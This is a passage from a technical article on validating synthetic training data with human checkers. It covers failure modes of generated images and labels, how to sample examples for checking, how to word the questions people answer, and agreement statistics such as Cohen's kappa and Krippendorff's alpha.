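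The researchers also examined conversations between two models with assigned roles, which the models sometimes swapped. In one, an actor was supposed to help an accountant prepare financial reports, but by the ninth message the accountant was doing the work and the actor was asking for the next request. Conversations with a swap averaged 20 messages, compared with 14 for the whole dataset. Swaps rarely occurred in the first six messages, so a checker who reads only the opening of each conversation would miss most of them.

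It is less clear how much harm comes from using generated instructions instead of human ones. Das and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model on 10,000 examples from each of two generated and two human-written datasets. They concluded that the human-written ones worked better, but their scores were mixed. On a test of word overlap with reference answers, the models trained on human datasets scored 0.139 and 0.081, and those trained on generated ones scored 0.121 and 0.051. On a second test, the best model trained on generated data scored 0.191, more than twice the score of either model trained on human data. The quality of the particular dataset seems to have mattered more than whether people wrote it.

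### The label word has more than one sense

ImageNet has two categories named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. The prompt "A photo of a crane" fits both and gives the generator no information about which one the developer wants.

WordNet, a database of English word meanings, separates the senses of an ambiguous word by giving each its own code, such as "cat.n.01" for the first noun sense of "cat". In *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?*, Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues (2025) tested 12 image-making models on WordNet concepts, using human feedback and automatic measures. The models ranked very differently than they do on ordinary image prompts, so a developer who wants pictures of defined concepts can't rely on a general ranking of image quality. The benchmark covers much more than ambiguous words, however.

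A word's usual associations can also distort an image when the intended sense is clear. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), researchers asked six generators for a plant cell. FLUX.1 put leaves inside the cell and DALL-E 3 put in a slice of orange, perhaps because pictures captioned "plant" so often show leaves and fruit. People still gave FLUX.1 the highest score of the six for its biology images, so a generator can be rated well overall even when an error makes one of its pictures useless as an example of its label.

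Even a word with one dictionary sense leaves open what counts as an instance. Bansal and Grover generated images from 80 prompt templates, including "a tattoo of a", "the origami" and "a plushie", each completed with the category's name. Whether a folded paper heron belongs under "heron" depends on what the classifier is for. The broad reading was useful in their case, because adding the generated images to real ones raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

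Dünkel and colleagues used a technique called textual inversion to fit an artificial "word" for each category to ImageNet photographs. The generator could take this word in place of the category's name. A classifier trained on ImageNet recognised 74% of the images made this way and 68% of those made with plain names. Some of the improvement probably came from matching ImageNet's photographic style, not just its category definitions.

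This failure is easy to miss because each picture looks correct on its own. A checker who is shown a construction crane and asked "Is this a crane?" will correctly say yes, even if the label meant the bird. Checkers can notice the mistake when the images under one label fall into two unrelated groups. If the generator uses the same wrong sense every time, there is no second group, and checkers need a written definition to find the mistake.

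### The examples are correct but all typical

The human category "bird" includes unusual members such as penguins as well as typical ones such as robins. An image generator given the prompt "a bird" tends to produce the kinds of birds that most often accompany that word in its training data. Every image may show a bird, but together the images cover a narrower range than the human category. This is a form of category drift, a growing difference between what a label covers in the generated data and what people apply it to.

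Kooper-Johnson and colleagues generated images of skin disease using prompts that specified a disease and a part of the body but no age or skin colour. None of the 20 generated people looked old, and only two appeared to have darker skin. The generators could produce darker skin when the prompt specified it, so its rarity here came from their defaults. A diagnostic model trained on such pictures would have few examples of how a rash looks on most of the world's population.

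Bansal and Grover measured variety with CLIP, a network that represents images and captions as lists of numbers. Their score was one minus the average similarity between images of the same category, so a higher score means more variety. Real photographs scored 0.30 and images generated from category names scored 0.26. Images generated from a real photograph without the category name scored 0.32, but people found the intended object in only 54% of them. Pictures of the wrong thing also add variety, so more variety is not always better.

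A narrow or unrepresentative dataset does the most damage when it replaces real data. Bansal and Grover trained classifiers only on generated images and found them about 30% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They attribute this to the large difference between generated and real images, including the lower variety of the generated ones. Classifiers trained on both kinds of image did as well on those photographs as classifiers trained only on real images.

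Filtering can narrow a category further. Dünkel and colleagues compared their filter with a simpler one that used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption. Both removed about nine in ten of the images that people had judged not to show the intended class. But the simpler filter also removed 36% of the images that did show the class, compared with 12% for theirs. The images the simpler filter wrongly removed tended to be difficult ones, so the remaining set made a classifier look more robust than it was.

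The facial expressions from Hareli and David went through a similar selection. Requiring a 95% likelihood of "happy" or "sad" leaves only unmistakable expressions. That suits psychologists who need clear stimuli, but a classifier trained on the same pictures would have no examples of faint or mixed smiles.

A batch of generated pictures can look alike and lack unusual cases that people would include. A checker who judges examples one at a time can't detect this problem. The agreement rate may even be higher than for real data, because people find typical examples easy to judge. The narrowing can build up when models train on one another's output over many rounds.

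### Subjective categories in generated text

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested whether generated text works less well when a category depends on personal judgement. They chose ten tasks, from sorting news by topic to detecting sarcasm, and ranked them by objectivity using 540 comparisons from 54 crowd workers. Each worker saw pairs of tasks and chose the more objective one, meaning the one people could do from clear features of the text without personal interpretation.

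GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then wrote 3,000 texts for each label. In one version it received only instructions, and in the other it was also given a few real texts each time. The researchers trained classifiers on equal amounts of real or generated text and tested them on real text. The table gives results for six of the tasks with the language model BERT. The scores are macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

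| Task, roughly from objective to subjective | Real text | Generated from instructions | Generated with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Spam messages | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Emotion on Reddit | 93.7% | 72.7% | 81.9% |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

Using text generated from instructions alone lowered scores by an average of 5.5 points on the four most objective tasks and 27.4 points on the six more subjective ones. Lack of variety may be part of the reason. Generated texts were generally less varied than real ones, even though the researchers had repeatedly asked the model for more diverse text. The shortfall in one measure, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, was significantly larger for the subjective tasks.

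Some of the largest gaps may depend less on human judgement than they seem to. In a second study, workers labelled a sample of the real test texts. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.51 for news topics but only 0.06 for humour and 0.01 for sarcasm. Yet BERT, after training on real data, was 97% accurate on humour and 90% on sarcasm, which would not be possible if the labels followed judgements that people make almost at random.

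The labels probably reflect how the datasets were put together. For instance, the sarcasm task uses headlines from selected news sources, so a classifier could succeed by recognising a source's style. GPT-3.5 could copy some of that style from examples, but not from an instruction alone. This would help explain why a few real texts raised the humour score by 31 points.

Irony was the exception to the general pattern, since texts generated with examples worked better than real ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that language models may be good at the creative task of writing an ironic post.

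The second study also found that, within eight of the ten tasks, classifiers trained on generated text were more accurate on texts that the workers agreed about more. This pattern was usually weaker for classifiers trained on real text. These results are consistent with the loss of atypical examples, because a classifier trained only on clear cases has little information about texts near the boundary between categories.

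GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the researchers warned that their results might not apply to better models, so the sizes of these gaps are best treated as historical. More recent work shows that a newer model can rely on different features of the text than people do, even when its answers match theirs fairly well overall.

### The generator uses different cues from people

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had four people and then GPT-5 rate 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). GPT-5's ratings correlated with each person's at about 0.6 to 0.8, while the people's ratings correlated with one another's at 0.53 to 0.68, so by this measure GPT-5's ratings could pass for another annotator's.

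The largest differences, however, depended on the type of text. GPT-5 gave high scores to news stories full of quotations, apparently counting the opinions of the people quoted. Human readers seem to have understood that a reporter was conveying someone else's view. For one short news story made up mostly of quotations, the average human and GPT-5 scores differed by 70 points. Humans gave higher scores than GPT-5 to forum and blog posts. Slang, emoticons and loose syntax raised the human scores, while GPT-5's depended more on what the posts said.

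The instructions may explain part of this. GPT-5's prompt included a rule against lowering a score because a text lacked emotion, and the human guidelines did not. That rule could have made GPT-5 less sensitive to tone. The instructions don't explain the quotations, since the prompt defined subjective text as expressing its author's opinions.

A classifier trained on these scores would learn to associate quotation marks with opinion, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

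Earlier models relied on simpler cues. Das and colleagues compared people's and GPT-3's choices of the more positive or more negative sentence in 5,000 pairs. They scored the sentences by their most emotional words and found that GPT-3's choices tended to follow these scores, while people's didn't. The difference was greatest where one sentence contained much stronger words than the other. For example, people judged "The food was exactly as it was advertised to be on the menu" more positive than an advertisement for "terrific" green tea, but GPT-3 chose the advertisement.

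A network trained on GPT-3's preferences correctly predicted people's choices 34% of the time, compared with 49% for one trained on human preferences. On a second dataset, where the choices were between answers to questions, the figures were 69% and 80%.

People sometimes rely on the worse cue. One question in the second dataset was whether Helen Keller ever read a novel by J. K. Rowling. GPT-4 chose the answer that Keller died in 1968, long before Rowling's first novel. People preferred the answer that she couldn't have read one because she was deaf and blind, but Keller read Braille. When a fact settles which answer is better, a model's departure from human preferences may be an improvement.

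Examples written by a model also contain different cues from those written by people. In one dataset, GPT-4 received social media posts with labels such as "fun" or "conflict" and wrote new posts to match. Das and colleagues ran style and emotion classifiers on both sets and found that the generated posts were more formal and used more metaphors. For example, GPT-4 turned a plea that began "Guysss please sponsor me" into a polished announcement about cycling for environmental causes. Among posts labelled "fun", those by people contained more irony, while GPT-4's contained more joy.

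A reader would probably accept the label on each of these posts, but a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise fun by cheerful words and then miss a dry joke. Classifiers trained on the generated posts had F1 scores between 0 and 0.2 lower than those trained on human posts, depending on the label. Labels with larger differences in style tended to have larger losses, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.81 for four of the five traits examined, though this evidence is only suggestive because there were few labels.

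A checker can recognise the problem by collecting the examples where people disagree with the intended label and looking for surface features they share, such as quotations, slang or one strong word.

### One answer replaces a spread of opinion

A model that always gives the majority's answer can match people well on average while leaving out all of their disagreement, as hard labels do for ambiguous photographs.

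Das and colleagues tested five language models on four datasets that recorded each annotator's answer, covering sentiment, offensive language, hate speech and moral beliefs. They told the models to answer as a diverse group of crowd workers and varied the settings that control randomness. Of the five models, ChatGPT matched the majority label most often and the minority label least often on every dataset. In one tweet, a 22-year-old joked about being an old lady. Four people rated the tweet's sentiment 1, 2, 4 and 4, while ChatGPT rated it 1 all five times.

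Raising the randomness of a model's output is a doubtful substitute for asking different people. It makes less likely words appear more often, but a view held by 40% of readers won't necessarily appear in 40% of the answers. In the study, a classifier trained on the models' labels also exaggerated the bias towards majority views and sometimes left out minority views completely.

GPT-5's ratings in the Estonian study also varied little between runs. Gailit and colleagues had it rate all 1,000 texts three times, and the runs correlated at 0.98. Individual scores still differed by as much as 40 points, especially for stories and plot summaries, but overall the runs were far more alike than any two people's ratings.

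Some of the variation in the human ratings, though, came from the order of the texts or the annotators' attention or mood, rather than from differences of opinion. Four months later, two annotators rated 250 of the texts again, most of them chosen because the original scores had conflicted. Their new ratings correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. They now agreed with each other much better, at 0.68, although neither remembered the earlier scores. One annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row, the next one could seem more objective. A model loses nothing of value by leaving out this part of the variation.

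People can also disagree because they lack expertise. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), student annotators agreed poorly about types of evaluative language, while models came closest to the labels of a trained linguist. A model's single answer is a failure only when it replaces differences that informed people would maintain on a second reading. Checking for this requires several people's judgements on the same example. Almost perfect agreement between repeated model runs on examples that divide those people is a warning sign.

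### Recognising each failure

| Failure | Data in which it is typical | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| The generator did not follow the request | Images of expert categories, fine details or exact quantities; long generated conversations | In a single example, the labelled thing or an essential part of it is missing |
| The label word has more than one sense | Images requested by category name alone | Examples under one label form unrelated groups, or don't fit the written definition |
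| The examples are all typical | Images from short prompts; heavily filtered datasets; text written for subjective labels | Each example is right, but the batch lacks unusual cases that people would include |
| The generator uses different cues | Preference labels; ratings of tone or subjectivity; posts written to match a label | The examples that people dispute share a surface feature, such as quotations or slang |
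| One answer replaces a spread of opinion | Model-made labels for offence, sentiment or moral judgement | Repeated runs give the same answer where informed people remain divided |

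## Choosing which examples to check and what to ask people

A developer with millions of synthetic examples can pay people to check only a few of them. The agreement rate can change a great deal depending on which examples are chosen, how the question is worded and who does the checking, even when the labels stay the same.

### Which examples to draw

A simple random sample, which gives every example the same chance of selection, can be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. If people reject 12 of 200 labels, the best estimate is that they would reject 6% of all labels. But checkers spend most of their time on ordinary examples, and rare categories barely appear. In a random sample of 384, a category that makes up 1% of the data contributes about four examples, too few to judge the quality of its labels.

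A stratified sample keeps rare categories from being missed. The developer divides the data into groups, such as categories or generators, and draws a set number of examples from each. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) studied ImageNet's labels by drawing ten images from each of its 1,000 categories. This kind of sample doesn't keep the groups in their true proportions, so an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset has to weight each group's rate by its share of the data.

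A developer who mainly wants to find disagreement can draw examples near the boundary between two categories. For images, a classifier's divided prediction can indicate where the boundary is. For text, disagreement between models can indicate it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) randomly sampled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They classified the texts themselves and had 13 language models classify them too. The models disagreed more on the texts that had also divided the three researchers. The researchers recommend that people first classify a small random sample, then review further texts on which models disagree.

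A boundary sample overstates how often people disagree with the labels. Suppose models disagree on 10% of a dataset, and people reject 40% of those labels but only 3% of the rest. Checking only the disputed examples gives a rejection rate of 40%, while the overall rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 3% = 6.7%. To estimate the overall rate, the developer has to check some examples on which the models agree. These can also reveal mistakes that the models share. If every model takes "crane" to mean the machine, a boundary sample may contain none of the pictures that should have shown a bird.

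All of these samples must come from the data that the model trains on. Developers filter, reword and deduplicate examples after generating them, and each step can change the error rate. Filtering can remove wrong labels, for example, and rewording can create them. Some training programs also repeat parts of a dataset. In a sample meant to estimate how often the model trains on a wrong label, an example used four times should be four times as likely to be selected as an example used once.

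### How many examples and how many answers

For a random sample, the usual formula for the number of examples is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected agreement rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With agreement near 90%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 examples. A margin of 3 points requires about 384.

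| Expected agreement rate | Examples for ±5 points | Examples for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | 203 |
| 90% | 138 | 384 |
| 70% | 323 | 896 |
| 50% | 384 | 1,067 |

The size of the dataset hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 384 examples work as well for 250 million maths problems as for 100,000. But these sample sizes give only one estimate for the whole dataset. A developer who wants a margin of error of 5 points for each of ten categories needs about 138 examples from each, or 1,380 in total.

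The formula is unreliable when checkers find few or no errors. If all 100 labels in a sample are correct, it gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. It is better to work out which error rates would make such a sample unlikely. If the true error rate is r, the chance that all 100 labels are correct is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 3%. A perfect score on 100 examples is therefore compatible with an error rate of roughly 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 examples without an error. Dünkel and colleagues' three errors in 300 images are compatible with error rates from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

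Preference labels can require more judgements, because people may only slightly favour one answer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number needed as n ≈ 2.63 / δ², where δ is the distance between the share of people who prefer one option and 50%. If a pilot finds that people prefer one model's answers 56% of the time, confirming the preference takes about 731 judgements. A developer could use the same rule when testing whether people prefer the answers that a dataset marks as better.

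The developer also has to decide how many people should judge each example. If K people judge each example and there are B judgements in total, the variance of the estimated agreement rate is (Kσ₁² + σ₂²) / B, where σ₁² measures how much examples differ and σ₂² measures how much people differ on the same example. This is lowest when K is 1, so judging a new example improves the estimate more than getting a second judgement on the same one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern for rankings of systems, which were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents.

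*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches a different conclusion about comparing two models. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 answers per example could make the results more reproducible. Its method accounts for variation both in people's answers to the same example and between examples, which probably explains much of the difference in conclusions.

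One judgement per example is efficient for estimating the error rate of synthetic data, but measuring the distribution of human labels takes many judgements per example. If people's true split on an image is 60/40, the share measured from ten people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 50 people. Estimating the error rate still requires some repeated judgements, because a single checker's mistakes can't be told apart from wrong labels. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled a stratified sample of 320 chatbot responses. A second expert then labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's.

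### Generating images where a network is undecided

An existing dataset may contain few examples near a boundary between categories, but researchers can generate more. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* to test whether images that divide artificial neural networks (ANNs) also divide people. They trained five classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used them to guide an image generator.

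In "uncertainty guidance", the program looks for an image that leaves one classifier undecided between two digits, such as 3 and 7. It minimises the loss L = H(p, q), where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction p and a target q that gives each digit a probability of one half. "Controversial guidance" uses two classifiers and the loss L = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂). One target puts high probability on 3 and the other on 7, so the loss is low only if the classifiers confidently disagree.

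Steering by classifiers alone can produce noise that people can't recognise as anything. Wei and colleagues therefore used a diffusion model trained on MNIST. Like Stable Diffusion, it removes noise step by step, and each of its 50 steps also includes a small correction:

xₜ₋₁ = D(xₜ) − γ∇L(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current image, D is the ordinary noise-removing step, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Noise removal moves the image towards plausible handwriting, and the correction moves it towards the boundary between the two digits.

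The researchers also asked people whether generated images looked like digits at all. They used the answers of 276 people to train a small network to predict the share who would say yes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares. They then used this network to steer the generator further and discarded images that scored below 0.5.

In the main experiment, 400 people each judged 500 images, choosing a digit from 0 to 9. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who got too many ordinary digits wrong. The other 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, or nearly six per image.

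People gave differing answers for more than half of the images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers went to the two intended digits, though often almost all of them went to just one of the two. The researchers counted an image as a success if it met this four-fifths threshold and each of the two digits got at least 10% of the answers. With about six answers per image, one person's mistake could be enough to meet the 10% minimum for a digit. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9 succeeded, compared with under 3% of those between 7 and 8.

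Wei and colleagues then trained a group classifier on everyone's answers mixed with ordinary MNIST digits. They trained a copy of this model further for each person, with that person's answers making up half of the data. On held-out images, the group model predicted people's answers about 20% more accurately than the original classifier. The individual models added about 5% when predicting that person's answers, with improvements for 241 of the 246 people.

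For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and the spread of people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after training on the group's answers. The low starting figure matters for boundary sampling because, although the classifiers helped to produce ambiguous images, this network's uncertainty before that training barely predicted which of those images would divide people most.

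The individual models also help to show whether people disagree because they are all unsure or because they consistently see different things. If people were only guessing, a person's past answers wouldn't help to predict their later ones. To test this further, the researchers fitted models to 18 people in a laboratory and paired them up. They then generated images meant to look like one digit to one member of a pair and a different digit to the other. The two people split between the intended digits only 3 percentage points more often than with the original images, but when they did split, each person saw the digit intended for them 12 points more often. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from stable differences between people, though the effect is modest.

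The method also worked on images from nine broad ImageNet categories, where people disagreed most about pairs such as frog and turtle. The group model's accuracy rose by about 4%, and the individual models' accuracy by about 2% more.

In a follow-up, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used facial emotions, which are more open to interpretation. They generated faces between pairs of six emotions, such as anger and fear, and kept a face only if a classifier scored it higher on both emotions than three-quarters of the real photographs in a standard collection. They excluded 34 of 100 participants for failing attention checks, and the other 66 gave 22,450 answers about 1,678 images. Participants gave differing answers for the vast majority of the images. Training one network on the group's answers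 raised the correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of people's answers from 0.26 to 0.85.

However, participants saw each face for only a fifth of a second and had to choose one of the six emotions. Some of their disagreement may come from the short glimpse, and some from faces that fitted none of the options. A developer checking training labels would normally let people look longer.

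A network's boundary may also be in a different place from people's. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated 300 images from mixtures of the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit". People were equally likely to answer "duck" or "rabbit" when the mixture was 47% to 49% rabbit, depending on a generator setting. Eight classifiers reached that point at 36% to 46%. People would therefore tend to see a duck in an image at a classifier's boundary, so a sample drawn there could miss many of the images that divide people most.

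Wei and colleagues add that networks trained on data from particular groups can't reveal all the ways people differ, especially across cultures. Boundary sampling is most useful for finding difficult cases and improving the written definitions, with a random sample used alongside it to measure the error rate.

### Naming a category or endorsing the label

The simplest question to ask people is whether the intended label fits. It takes little effort to answer and is good enough for finding pictures that show nothing recognisable, but people may accept a label they would never have chosen.

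ImageNet's creators searched the web for each category's name and asked workers to select the pictures that contained the named object, without telling them the other categories. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the task with about 14 possible labels per image, each shown on its own. For nearly 40% of the images, people accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. Some of these images contained several objects, but people often accepted multiple labels even for a single object. Someone shown only one of ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds can't be expected to know that another breed fits the dog better.

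When the researchers showed the most plausible labels together and asked which one best described the main object, people chose far fewer labels. The majority choice matched ImageNet's label for only about 80% of the images, even though that label was among the options. Agreement on the same data can therefore be much higher when people answer a yes-or-no question than when they choose between labels.

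Free naming also removes the influence of the list. It can reveal that people see something the developer never considered, as when participants in the mixup pilot named animals that weren't in the blend. But it takes more work, because someone has to decide whether "wading bird" counts as agreement with "heron". For most checks, a short list with close alternatives and a "none of these" option is a reasonable compromise. Models can suggest the alternatives, as they did for Tsipras and colleagues.

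### Whether checkers should see the intended label

Showing people a label before they answer can change their judgement, especially for subjective categories. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a test of this with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, five people marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination, which GPT-4 had also labelled. When workers did not see GPT-4's labels, a majority of them chose 40% of the themes it had assigned. When other workers saw the labels as suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%.

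The suggestions also changed how often workers identified themes. Unaided workers found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, while workers who saw suggestions found it in 19. Seeing suggestions didn't save time, although those workers also had to rate them. They reported more confidence in their answers but did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

A smaller test found that seeing a model's labels influenced annotators less. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 passages and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. But two annotators and 40 passages are weak evidence against the large effect that Schroeder and colleagues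 found.

The effort of rejecting a label also affects whether people reject it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested carbon emissions figures from company reports. When people had to supply the right figure after flagging a wrong one, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The correct answer was in the table, so the problem isn't limited to matters of opinion. A developer can avoid it by making "wrong" as quick to select as "right" and asking for corrections in a separate round.

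It is safest to collect people's independent answers before showing them the intended label. The *WhoSaidIt* (2026) project, which labels text by attributes of the speaker, did this with a model's labels. Showing the labels afterwards was still useful because the model had caught cases people overlooked, such as a speaker who said something didn't look vegetarian. An agreement rate should use only the answers people gave before seeing the label.

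### Own answers, predictions and confidence

Asking people to predict others' answers, as in the mixup study, can require fewer people, since one thoughtful person can estimate how a group would split. But minority views may disappear from the data. Asking for people's own answers avoids this and lets researchers look for stable individual differences, as Wei and colleagues did.

Stated confidence helps distinguish people who are unsure from those who firmly disagree, and it improved the labels in the mixup study. Confidence is comparable only between people who answered under the same conditions, because seeing suggestions made Schroeder and colleagues' workers more confident. Response time is a rough substitute that takes no extra effort. People took longer over images that divided the group, with correlations of 0.55 for the digits and 0.42 for the faces.

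### Comparing two labels without showing their source

When a dataset has both human and model labels, experts can compare them without knowing which is which. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) used this method for patterns of biased thinking, such as concluding from a single failed interview that you will never get a job. The data came from 2,530 messages to therapists that human annotators had already labelled. Where two annotators had judged the same message, they agreed only 33.7% of the time.

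Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label every message five times and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. Classifiers learned these labels better than the human ones. For the main distortion in each message, the F1 score was 0.56 with GPT-4's labels and 0.38 with human labels. But each classifier was tested on labels from the same source as its training data, so the higher score shows that GPT-4 was more consistent, but not whether its labels were correct.

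The researchers drew 101 messages at random from those where the human and GPT-4 labels differed. Two practising clinicians, one of them a co-author, and a psychology researcher saw each message with the two labels in random order. They could choose either label, both, neither, or partial agreement with one label.

All three experts divided their choices almost evenly between the human and GPT-4 labels. They barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two agreed moderately with each other, at 0.44. The third rejected both labels in 45% of cases, while the other two did so in 5% and 9%. If the researchers had forced the experts to choose a label, the third expert's objections would have looked like support for one of the two.

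The result doesn't show that the two sets of labels are equally good. With 101 cases, the margin of error around an even split is about 10 points, so the study could have missed a modest preference. The sample also contained only disputed messages, so we can't use it to estimate how often either source is right overall. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the messages were part of the problem. Many described events and feelings without stating the thoughts behind them, and a therapist would have asked further questions before naming a distortion.

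### Whom to ask

Experts are the natural choice when the category takes training to recognise. Asking more untrained people doesn't help if none of them can tell breeds of terrier apart. They may even agree on the wrong definition. In the study by Imamovic and colleagues, the annotators' agreement with each other about whether a text was evaluative was 0.38, on a scale like kappa's, but the trainee linguists' agreement with the senior researcher was only 0.30.

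Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, as the three psychology experts showed. Experts seem to agree more when the question concerns something visible in the text. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters agreed at 0.80 on how far emotional-support replies soothed the user. That measure gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.20, but the gap is large.

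Crowd workers are cheaper and suit categories that most people know, though their answers contain more noise. Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 crowd workers classify the political texts. The workers disagreed most on the texts that had divided the researchers, so their answers could help find difficult cases. But they matched the researchers' labels much less often than the language models did. A developer should include some obvious examples to identify careless workers, and should recruit extra people, since Wei and colleagues had to exclude more than a third of theirs. Excluding people just for disagreeing with the intended label would make the agreement rate meaningless.

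In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A company that asks only its own staff who are enthusiastic about AI to check a model's labels may therefore overestimate how accurate the labels are.

For labels such as "offensive" or "helpful", the people the model will affect have the strongest claim to set the standard. If they disagree among themselves, a few representatives won't be enough. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that, with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many examples each rater judges. For a fixed total number of judgements, its bound on the error is lowest when each judgement comes from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator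 Modeling* (2026) likewise finds that accounting for each rater's habits increases the number of people needed, from 40 to 100 per example in one analysis of a safety dataset.

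## Measuring agreement and interpreting the result

The simplest way to compare people's answers with the intended labels is the agreement rate, the number of matches divided by the number of examples checked. Whether a rate of, say, 88% is good depends on how common each label is, how many categories there are and how often people agree with one another.

### Correcting for chance

Even two people who label at random will match on some examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

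κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement rate and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. pₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of examples that people gave the label multiplied by the share that has it as the intended label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose people check 100 comments and agree with the intended label on 88. If the intended labels and people's labels are each half "toxic" and half "harmless", pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and kappa is 0.76. If both sets are 90% "harmless", pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.33.

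| | Labels equally common | 90% harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both toxic | 44 | 4 |
| Both harmless | 44 | 84 |
| Intended toxic, people chose harmless | 6 | 6 |
| Intended harmless, people chose toxic | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.33 |

In the second dataset, people confirmed only 4 of the 10 toxic labels, so a classifier trained on it would learn about toxicity mostly from comments that people consider harmless. The agreement rate obscures this problem because it also counts the 84 easy matches.

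Kappa is also less stable when one label is rare. If people had confirmed one more toxic label, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.41 in the second dataset but only from 0.76 to 0.78 in the first. It is therefore best to report the full table of counts along with kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped examples:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

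For unordered categories, Dₒ is how often two answers about the same example differ, and Dₑ is how often two answers drawn at random from all the answers would differ. In the two datasets above, alpha is 0.76 and 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Fleiss' kappa is another measure for more than two annotators.

The 14 political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated include a real case similar to the invented one. The three researchers agreed on 88.0% of their paired judgements about whether World Bank loan conditions concerned fiscal policy, and on 88.7% of those about whether descriptions of state-media videos portrayed Western dysfunction. But alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.39 for Western dysfunction, which was a rare label.

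When categories have an order, a near miss may matter less than a large error. Weighted kappa therefore gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the two categories. With eight categories, confusing two neighbours counts a seventh as much as confusing the two extremes under linear weights, and a forty-ninth as much under quadratic weights.

In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) used these weights to check synthetic answers to exam-style questions. They had asked a Claude model for eight kinds of answer, from exactly right to contradictory, including a partial answer and a correct answer with a false claim added. Two annotators shared the work of relabelling 1,638 of the answers. Kappa was 0.78 without weights, 0.83 with linear weights and 0.88 with quadratic weights, which means many disagreements were between similar categories.

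Under a convention from 1977, the weighted values count as "almost perfect" and the unweighted one only as "substantial". These names are a poor guide to whether data is good enough, since the same labels can fall under either one depending on the weighting. Yotkova and colleagues had only one person judge each answer, so they couldn't measure how often people would agree with one another.

### Comparing soft labels with people's answers

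The agreement rate compares a single answer from each side, so it loses most of the information in a soft label. Suppose again that 60% of people see a cat in an image and 40% see a dog. Label A gives cat 90% and dog 10%, and label B gives cat 45% and dog 55%. If we compare only the most likely category, A matches people and B doesn't, even though B is much closer to the human label distribution.

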